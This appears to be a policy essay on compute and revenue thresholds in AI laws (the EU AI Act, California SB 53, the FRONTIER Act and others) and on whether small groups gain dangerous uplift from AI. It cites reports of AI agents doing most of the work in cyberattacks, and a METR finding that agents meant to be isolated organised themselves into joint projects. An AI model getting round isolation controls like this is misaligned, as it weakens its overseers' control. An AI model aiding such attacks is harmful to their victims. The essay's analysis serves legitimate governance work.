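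The November rule limits chip rental only for companies from arms-embargoed countries. Five people in Brazil who rent a few dozen chips to run a published model need no licence, and neither does the data centre that serves them. Even a Chinese company can rent up to the limit. It might also try to rent from several unlinked data centres, although training one model across them would be slow.

The limits are a much bigger problem for a company that wants to train a frontier model. At the same 40% of peak speed, the roughly 760 H100s that a data centre may rent out within the limit would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Distillation reduces the computation a company needs, but it still requires chips and a better model that someone has already trained.

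Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His remark is consistent with the arithmetic, and a company that could easily replace the chips would have little reason to complain about the ban. But one remark does not show how long the delay is.

AI chips are also harder to replace than computers were in 2000, when buyers could build a cluster from parts sold worldwide. BIS found in 2025 that many foreign developers of advanced models were using chips made with American technology. Chip limits will become ineffective if China learns to make enough comparable chips, or if developers find ways to train frontier models with far fewer chips.

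For now, limits on computing power seem worth having against large developers, but they have little effect on a small group that only wants to use a model. To keep a dangerous capability from such a group, a government has to restrict the model itself before anyone publishes or steals the weights.

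## Deciding whether an AI developer is covered

Laws on AI developers can apply before anyone outside the company has the model's weights, when safeguards do the most good. They require developers to test their models, plan for disasters and report accidents, but mostly do not require permission before a release. The main European and American laws set different compute thresholds, and American lawmakers have added the developer's revenue as a criterion. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, warns that seemingly small disagreements over definitions and scope can hold up legislation.

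### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. Tokens are the pieces that software splits the training text into, often a word or part of one. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one.

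Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well under half of California's 10²⁶. Meta published the same figure.

The formula overstates training compute if it counts every parameter in a model that uses only some of them at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model far above the threshold.

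The formula also leaves out some of the computation used to build a modern model. After the main training run, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked. California counts this computation, along with any later fine-tuning, and the European Commission's guidelines also count computation used to generate artificial training data. Developers know these figures, but most leading ones no longer publish them, so outsiders often have to guess.

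### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based and however few people it employs. These companies must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models.

If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce any serious risks it finds, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents.

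A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that specific characteristics of its model make it an exception. Poor scores on capability tests would be the obvious evidence. If the Commission isn't convinced, the extra duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It may consider the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. DeepSeek-V3 could come under the stricter rules this way. The EU therefore uses compute to decide which models to examine first, and officials can then include models below the threshold or exempt models above it.

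Epoch AI, a research group, had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, so the rule probably now covers well over a dozen developers. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, though the compliance deadline for models released before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, is August 2027.

Even a developer that is clearly covered may not know what it has to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* found that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and suggested that this may be partly because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear.

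### California, New York and Illinois

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and the law took effect in January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls it the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems.

Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

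Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, so a smaller company above the 10²⁶ threshold risks much less by ignoring its duties under SB 53.

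The legislature amended New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to follow California's law closely, with the same two thresholds. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) had listed it among the enacted laws by October. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that all three states use revenue only to decide which frontier developers count as large.

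| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who is covered | Who has heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers of general-purpose models | Those whose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or whose model the Commission designates |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
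| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Developers of frontier models, defined much as in California | Large frontier developers |

Few companies are above the American thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. A few more companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, already have far more than $500 million in revenue and could qualify by training one large enough model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, lists which companies to cover among California's early choices that will shape its policy for years.

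### What 10²⁶ FLOP costs

An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million.

| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (EU threshold) | 7 million | $14 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 27 million | $53 million |
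| 10²⁶ (California threshold) | 70 million | $140 million |
| 10²⁷ | 700 million | $1.4 billion |

The method gives an estimate of 27 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which is close enough for this purpose to the roughly 31 million that Meta reported. The table covers only the computation that counts towards the threshold. Developers also pay for staff, data and many failed experiments, so any developer that trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP must be wealthy or have wealthy backers.

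So a compute threshold is also a wealth threshold, and California nearly enacted one stated in dollars. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have covered models whose training cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later still starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, so it also leaves out smaller models, though it imposes lighter duties.

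The link between compute and wealth weakens as chips improve. If the price of computation halved every two years, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $35 million in 2030, which many start-ups could raise.

### Why revenue matters in California

A revenue condition protects those start-ups. Even as training costs fall, a company with $500 million in annual sales can presumably afford a compliance department. The condition therefore spares small firms a burden, but revenue is a very weak indicator of how dangerous their models are.

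The bill originally set the revenue threshold for a large developer at $100 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that the bill's supporters raised this to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. For the same reason, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation. A company with $200 million in revenue therefore avoided the heavier duties because of a political compromise, without anyone having to show that its models were safer than a larger company's.

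The condition can miss a laboratory that has plenty of money but sells nothing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and by the following spring it had raised about $3 billion without releasing a product. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 20 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, calls this gap the "Ilya loophole".

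Such a laboratory would still be a frontier developer in California once it began a large enough training run. But developers must publish a transparency report only when they release a model, and only large developers must send summaries of the risks from internal use. If the laboratory did not release its model, the public might learn nothing about it until something went wrong.

Criminals mostly can't misuse a model that has no customers, but thieves can copy its weights, and an AI agent working inside the company can cause damage. In some ways an unreleased model calls for more reporting, because outsiders can't test it.

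A federal discussion draft in June 2026 would have widened the loophole. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft counted a developer as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, so a laboratory without sales would have had no duties under that part of the draft, however large its model.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute can be a good way to decide whom to examine even if it is a poor measure of danger. They thought regulators should use compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but should not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. Matteo Pistillo and colleagues reached a similar view in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025).

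Some over-inclusion is acceptable in a filter. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer spends money on tests that find nothing, but a well-designed law then requires little more. A compute threshold also excludes almost all other developers with little effort on their part. A university department or start-up that adapts someone else's model can usually tell in minutes that it is far below 10²⁵ operations, and doesn't need to run any tests to prove it.

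Arnold and Bernardo expected any fixed number to go out of date, but in their comments for LawAI they agreed that compute thresholds combined with other measures are preferable to developer-level ones for now.

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data and methods let small models overtake large ones. One of her examples was Llama 3 8B, which came out a few months after the much bigger Falcon 180B and outperformed it.

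This example is less damaging than it looks, because in large part it shows that parameter count is a bad proxy. Falcon 180B has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's makers used 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Falcon took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama about 7 × 10²³, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute.

But a fivefold gap in under a year is still large, and it supports Hooker's main point. If methods improve that fast, a capability that first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP may soon be available in one trained with 10²⁵. Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown responded to this kind of worry in 2023, arguing that the developers with the most compute will usually discover a dangerous capability first, which gives governments time to prepare before it spreads. That is a good reason to watch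 the largest developers closely, but it helps only if governments use the time, and it doesn't make later models trained with less compute any safer.

These papers, apart from the one by Pistillo and colleagues, predate most reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released an early one, o1-mini, in September 2024. It was smaller and cheaper than the related o1-preview but scored 70% on a mathematics competition for American school students, against about 45% for o1-preview. OpenAI did not publish the training compute of either model, but the result suggested that a model's size mattered less than how its developer had trained it to reason.

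Since then, developers have put much more computation into that kind of training. SB 53 counts it, so the threshold covers some of what it seemed to miss with o1-mini. The threshold does not count inference compute, which costs a user far less than training costs a developer. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating a billion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Even at 10% of the chips' peak speed, that would cost less than $5,000 at the same rental price, while the training run cost about $53 million.

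Training compute indicates how rich the developer is, but not how much a user could spend on running the model. A law on developers can partly make up for this by requiring them to test each model with as much inference as a determined user could afford. If a model becomes dangerous only after days of work on one problem, a quick test will miss it, wherever the law sets the compute threshold.

Compute seems worth keeping as a first filter for general-purpose models, as long as nobody assumes that a model below the threshold is safe. The European rule is better than California's in this respect because officials can designate a smaller model when they have evidence that it poses a risk.

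### The dispute over 10²⁵

The argument about where to set the threshold has moved to Congress. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory independent testing, with a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and government power to block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). A draft bill the company circulated in the autumn uses the same threshold.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that rich laboratories could absorb the costs of the rules more easily than their smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The same article reports that the leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP, 100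 times the proposed threshold.

"Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most start-ups use models that others have trained. But Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP no longer marks the frontier. That much computation costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford, and more start-ups will be able to afford it as prices fall. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in rules that it can afford to follow and some competitors can't.

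The objection is weaker if the purpose of the law is to prevent disasters. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and better methods now let a developer get much more out of the same computation. A model trained with 1% of the leaders' compute may be harmless or may be able to help someone build a weapon, and that percentage isn't enough to determine which. Tests could be, and a law could make them cheap for developers near the threshold and impose the expensive duties only on developers whose models do badly. The EU already applies its stricter rules at 10²⁵ FLOP, so developers who sell there have to do much of this work anyway.

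Safety advocates criticised the same draft as too weak. Hashim (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before it could stop a dangerous model. Both criticisms can be right, since a law can cover many companies and require too little of each.

### Three federal bills

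Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It grew out of the June discussion draft, which proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The bill therefore has three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

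| Tier in the July text | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, pay for a yearly independent audit |
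| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed outside body to assess its safety work continuously |

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts the top tier at roughly five companies.

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), partly closes the Ilya loophole by dropping the revenue condition for the lowest tier, so a laboratory with no sales would have at least the basic duties. It would still avoid the yearly audit required of the large tier, because that tier has both a revenue and a spending threshold. A laboratory with $3 billion to spend could stay out of the large tier by keeping its revenue at or below $50 million over three years.

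The bill's emergency power has no revenue condition. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Leaving out the revenue condition seems sensible, because a small company may deserve less paperwork, but its size is no reason to let it keep running a model that poses such a risk. The power would still not cover a developer below 10²⁶ FLOP, however dangerous its model, and the bill lets officials raise this compute threshold but not lower it.

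The rules classify the same companies differently, as the four hypothetical developers below show. The examples assume that all four offer their models in the EU and that the Commission has made no special designation.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five researchers with a rich backer, no revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered |
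| A laboratory with no revenue, $2 billion in AI spending over three years and a model at 2 × 10²⁶ | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer | Lowest tier |
| A company with $2 billion in revenue each year, $4 billion in AI spending over three years and a model at 2 × 10²⁶ | Presumed systemic risk | Large frontier developer | Large tier |
| A retailer with $50 billion in annual revenue that slightly adapts someone else's model | No systemic-risk duties | Not covered | Not covered |

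The retailer is by far the biggest organisation in the table, but none of these thresholds covers it. That is the right result if the retailer adds little to the model's abilities, and excluding such companies is the main advantage of considering compute before revenue. The five researchers are a harder case because their model is below the American thresholds but might be as capable as one that cost several times more two years earlier.

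Trahan has since revised her bill, which competes with two newer proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three would now override stronger state laws, so a developer would also have to check the state thresholds.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, would require developers to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, promises oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", which equates advanced with dangerous. The most advanced models may often be the most dangerous, but the case for a compute threshold depends on how often this is true.

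Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use, and officials could limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) uses the term "frontier labs" for the companies the Act is meant to cover and gives no numerical threshold.

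The choice of threshold matters more in these two bills than in California's SB 53. A company wrongly covered by SB 53 publishes some reports it didn't need to, while one wrongly covered by a licensing law may have to keep a harmless product off the market until officials decide. That is a reason to set a higher threshold or to create a quick way to approve harmless models.

### Six named companies

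The White House has avoided this problem by naming the companies. According to *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026), the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

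A list of named companies shows clearly who has made a commitment, and a company can't avoid being covered by keeping a training run just below a compute threshold. A list suits a voluntary agreement, because each company has to consent anyway. There are so few frontier laboratories that a list may cover most of the same companies as a compute threshold would.

But the accord doesn't bind a company that hasn't signed. The six signatories don't include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. A new laboratory that trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP next month would have duties in California from the day the run began, but none under the accord until it signed.

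## Testing whether size still tracks capability

All six companies in the White House accord are rich, and matching them would take a newcomer a fortune in training costs alone. But most people who might do harm with AI will use a model somebody else has built instead of training their own. Whether a size threshold still covers them depends on how much of an organisation's work the model can do for them, which varies considerably with the kind of work.

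### What an organisation supplies

Testing a threshold means working out what harm lawmakers wanted to prevent, what an organisation contributes to causing it, and whether a small group could now get the same thing from AI. Six contributions cover most cases.

| Function | What a large organisation has | What to ask about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Specialists on the staff | Can a novice with AI do the specialist's part? |
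| Labour | Many people working at once | Can agents do the work, and who checks it? |
| Coordination | Managers, plans and meetings | Can agents share a long job without losing track of it? |
| Money | Income, savings or backers | What does the AI cost, and what does it make cheaper? |
| Materials | Suppliers, laboratories, weapons | Does the harm need anything physical? |
| Secrecy | Security staff and loyal members | Is a plan harder to discover if fewer people know about it? |

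The most useful evidence comes from testing people who resemble these small actors. A model that does well in a virology exam may be little help to somebody who doesn't know what to ask it. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with other tools they have, such as a search engine.

A size threshold becomes useless only when enough small actors can cause the harm it is meant to prevent, so some uplift for small actors is not sufficient. Large actors get uplift too and may stay far ahead, but their lead does not keep the threshold useful, because a small group that can cause a disaster is dangerous even if a large one could cause a bigger disaster.

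A lawmaker also cannot average the six answers, because a plan usually fails if any essential part is missing. Suppose a small group needs expertise, labour and materials, and has an independent 10% chance of obtaining each. Its chance of getting all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If AI raises the chances for expertise and labour to 90%, the total becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. The group is 81 times as likely to succeed, but it will still fail more than nine times in ten. Further improvements in AI advice cannot raise its chance of success above 10% until it finds the materials.

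### An example with 1,000 actors

Suppose a law could apply to 1,000 actors, of which 40 are large. At first, 20 actors are dangerous and 18 of those are large, so a threshold that covers only large actors catches 90% of the dangerous ones. After AI spreads, 50 actors are dangerous but only 20 of those are large, so the same threshold catches 40%.

| | Size threshold, before | Size threshold, after | No threshold, after |
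|---|---|---|---|
| Actors covered | 40 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous actors caught | 18 of 20 | 20 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Dangerous actors missed | 2 | 30 | 0 |
| False alarms | 22 | 20 | 950 |

The officials who apply this threshold might not notice the problem, because they examine only the 40 large actors. Among those, they would find two more dangerous actors than before and two fewer false alarms. Large actors also remain much more likely to be dangerous, since half of them are, compared with about 3% of the small ones. The officials would discover the problem only if they examined actors below the threshold. In a random sample of 100 small actors, they would probably have found no dangerous ones at first, but would now expect to find about three.

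Abolishing the threshold would catch every dangerous actor but also raise 950 false alarms. Compared with keeping it, officials would catch 30 more dangerous actors and flag 930 more harmless ones, or 31 for each extra dangerous actor caught. Before AI spread, that ratio would have been 479 to one. Whether 31 is acceptable depends on what the law does to the people it covers. It seems reasonable to send 31 harmless start-ups a short form to find one that could cause a disaster, but not to freeze 31 harmless groups' bank accounts.

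These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Research can at least suggest which kinds of harm have moved closer to the pattern in the "after" columns.

### Dozens of agents and one researcher

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that AI can replace a large workforce. A formal proof spells out every step, including the many that a human author would skip, so that a computer can check it. Mathematicians expected a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that one of them held a five-year grant for the work. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete formal proof, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave the only mathematical guidance, occasionally telling the agents which part to do next.

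Peng had more help than that suggests. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems are proved and which still need work. Peng built the platform with three other people, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory. It did much of what a layer of managers would have done, and other people can now use it.

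The finished proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the main shared library of computer-checked mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who in 2024 started a community effort to do the same work, told Anthropic that proofs produced this way are now robust enough for others to build on.

Formal proof suits agents unusually well because a computer can immediately check whether each step is valid. Few other jobs can be checked perfectly. If an agent writes a misleading intelligence report or misjudges a supplier, it may continue for days before anyone notices, and a small group has few people to look for such mistakes.

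Still, some people are getting a whole staff's work from agents in less tidy fields. In *The Rise of the One-Person Institution*, Fedasiuk (2026) describes automating the job he once did at the US State Department. His service reads 25,000 news stories a day and publishes 22 reports in the style of diplomatic cables. In *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, published in Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation writes that dissidents can now do for ten or a hundred dollars what used to cost thousands. Both men are enthusiasts describing their own projects, and neither measured quality. But the 950 false alarms might be people like them, since most small groups that gain new abilities from AI will use them for ordinary or admirable purposes.

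Agents may not need a person to organise them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, though meant to be isolated from one another, organised themselves into joint projects and reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

### Attacks by very small teams

Crime is closer to what the thresholds are meant to address, and the main evidence on it comes from AI companies that catch people misusing their models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and emergency services. Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* reports that some ransom demands reached six figures and that the criminal relied on the AI for strategic decisions, such as which data to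 target.

That November Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work, and said it believed a state was behind it. The campaign is evidence that agents can replace the labour of hackers. It is often cited as proof that small groups can now do what states do, but it does not show that a group without a state's money and protection could have run it.

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provided better evidence on small groups. It covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals. In one case, affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, two people whom Anthropic identified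 as undergraduates in Hunan, China, used groups of agents against roughly fifty organisations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The pair obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical. Nobody knows how many other pairs of students tried something similar and failed. One person could also do a lot with a computer before AI. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that disabled thousands of machines, a substantial share of the internet at the time. Headcount was never a very good guide to who could cause trouble online, so there was less of a link between size and capability for AI to weaken.

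In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, how much the model had helped, and the actual or potential damage. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

In the same study, an attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28). Squaring that figure suggests that skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. If the result holds more widely, it matters for size thresholds, because employing skilled people is one of the main advantages of a large organisation.

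But Guru and colleagues selected only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample is not random. They also concede that better detection may explain some of the increase. Their score measures how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded.

A randomised trial avoids these problems. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the research organisation RAND ran from September 2025 to January 2026 at the request of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). RAND gave 157 people three practice attacks to carry out from start to finish, and half of the participants could use AI.

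AI made little difference to most results. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds, but almost no one finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance. AI helped novices most at the beginning, perhaps by giving them enough understanding or confidence to keep going. The model also refused some requests from half of the participants who had AI.

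The trial and the threat reports seem to conflict because they describe different people. Aguirre and colleagues measured how well ordinary volunteers did on set tasks with 2025 models. Anthropic's investigators saw people who had chosen crime, could pick weak targets, and often had months to build a system of agents. A lawmaker concerned about rare disasters should give more weight to the second group, since a threshold fails if a few small actors succeed, even if the average one fails.

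### Novices in the laboratory

Biology has had more trials than any other dangerous field, and their results depend heavily on whether the participants worked at a computer or in a laboratory.

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biological security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four sets that allowed the comparison. The models often did better alone, so the novices' involvement apparently lowered the results.

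A blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that novices got about 5% of answers right without AI and 17% with it. These scores are less alarming than the multiplier suggests, since someone who still gets most answers wrong is not ready to run a weapons programme. For a threshold, though, the comparison with experts may matter more, because a large organisation would have to hire those experts.

The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found no such advantage. For eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on harmless tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. About half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%),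 compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the result is hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 40% would succeed with AI and 19% without. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did tend to get further through the steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight handicap) to 2.62.

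In a smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no bench experience to complete a common, harmless procedure. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, and experts also helped anyone who got stuck.

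Internal studies by Britain's AISI are less reassuring about laboratory work than the findings of Hong and colleagues. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the studies found novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus.

The usual explanation for the novices' failure in the big trial is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing a job and can't easily learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested that explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

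One task required people to choose the right components and method before doing any practical work. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials and 12 finished the task. According to the notebooks, 31 of the 60 had used the wrong components or the wrong method in their last attempt, so they could not have succeeded however skilled they were. Among the other 29, the success rate was 41%. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, which made poor practical skill seem to be the reason so few finished.

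That figure may be a little high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Even so, it makes the trial less reassuring. Practical skill was not the only obstacle, since bad advice from the models caused many of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a rerun of the trial with current models might well find more uplift.

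Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that a lack of laboratory experience is a poor safeguard for a government to rely on. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) reviewed the wider research in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and still regard practical skill as a substantial barrier. They think a lone actor gains mainly information, while an organised group can turn the same information into a working operation because its members can pool skills and equipment.

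If Chan and colleagues are right, AI could make size a better guide to biological danger for a while, by helping groups with laboratories more than people without them, though those groups needn't be large. They also suggest that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, since they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. A few biology graduates would be more worrying than the undergraduates and office workers in most of these trials, but a headcount test would not distinguish between them.

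### Aum Shinrikyo and the need for materials

The trials supplied a fully equipped laboratory. A real group would have to get one, and the history of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo suggests that even a rich organisation may struggle once it has one. By 1995 Aum had around 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, assets worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and some trained scientists. It spent years trying to make biological weapons and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with them. It did kill people with a chemical weapon, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, when thousands were injured and 13 died, far fewer than its leaders had hoped.

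Aum's failure only partly supports the common argument that AI will not give small groups such weapons. The argument is that if thousands of members and a fortune were not enough, access to AI won't be either. Aum does show that money and staff don't guarantee success, and a size test would have greatly overestimated the sect's biological programme. But Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a study published in 2011, stressed how much the sect's scientists lacked practical know-how. AI might provide that, though it can't provide the money and staff Aum had. A group today with Aum's money and a good model to correct its mistakes could be more dangerous than Aum was.

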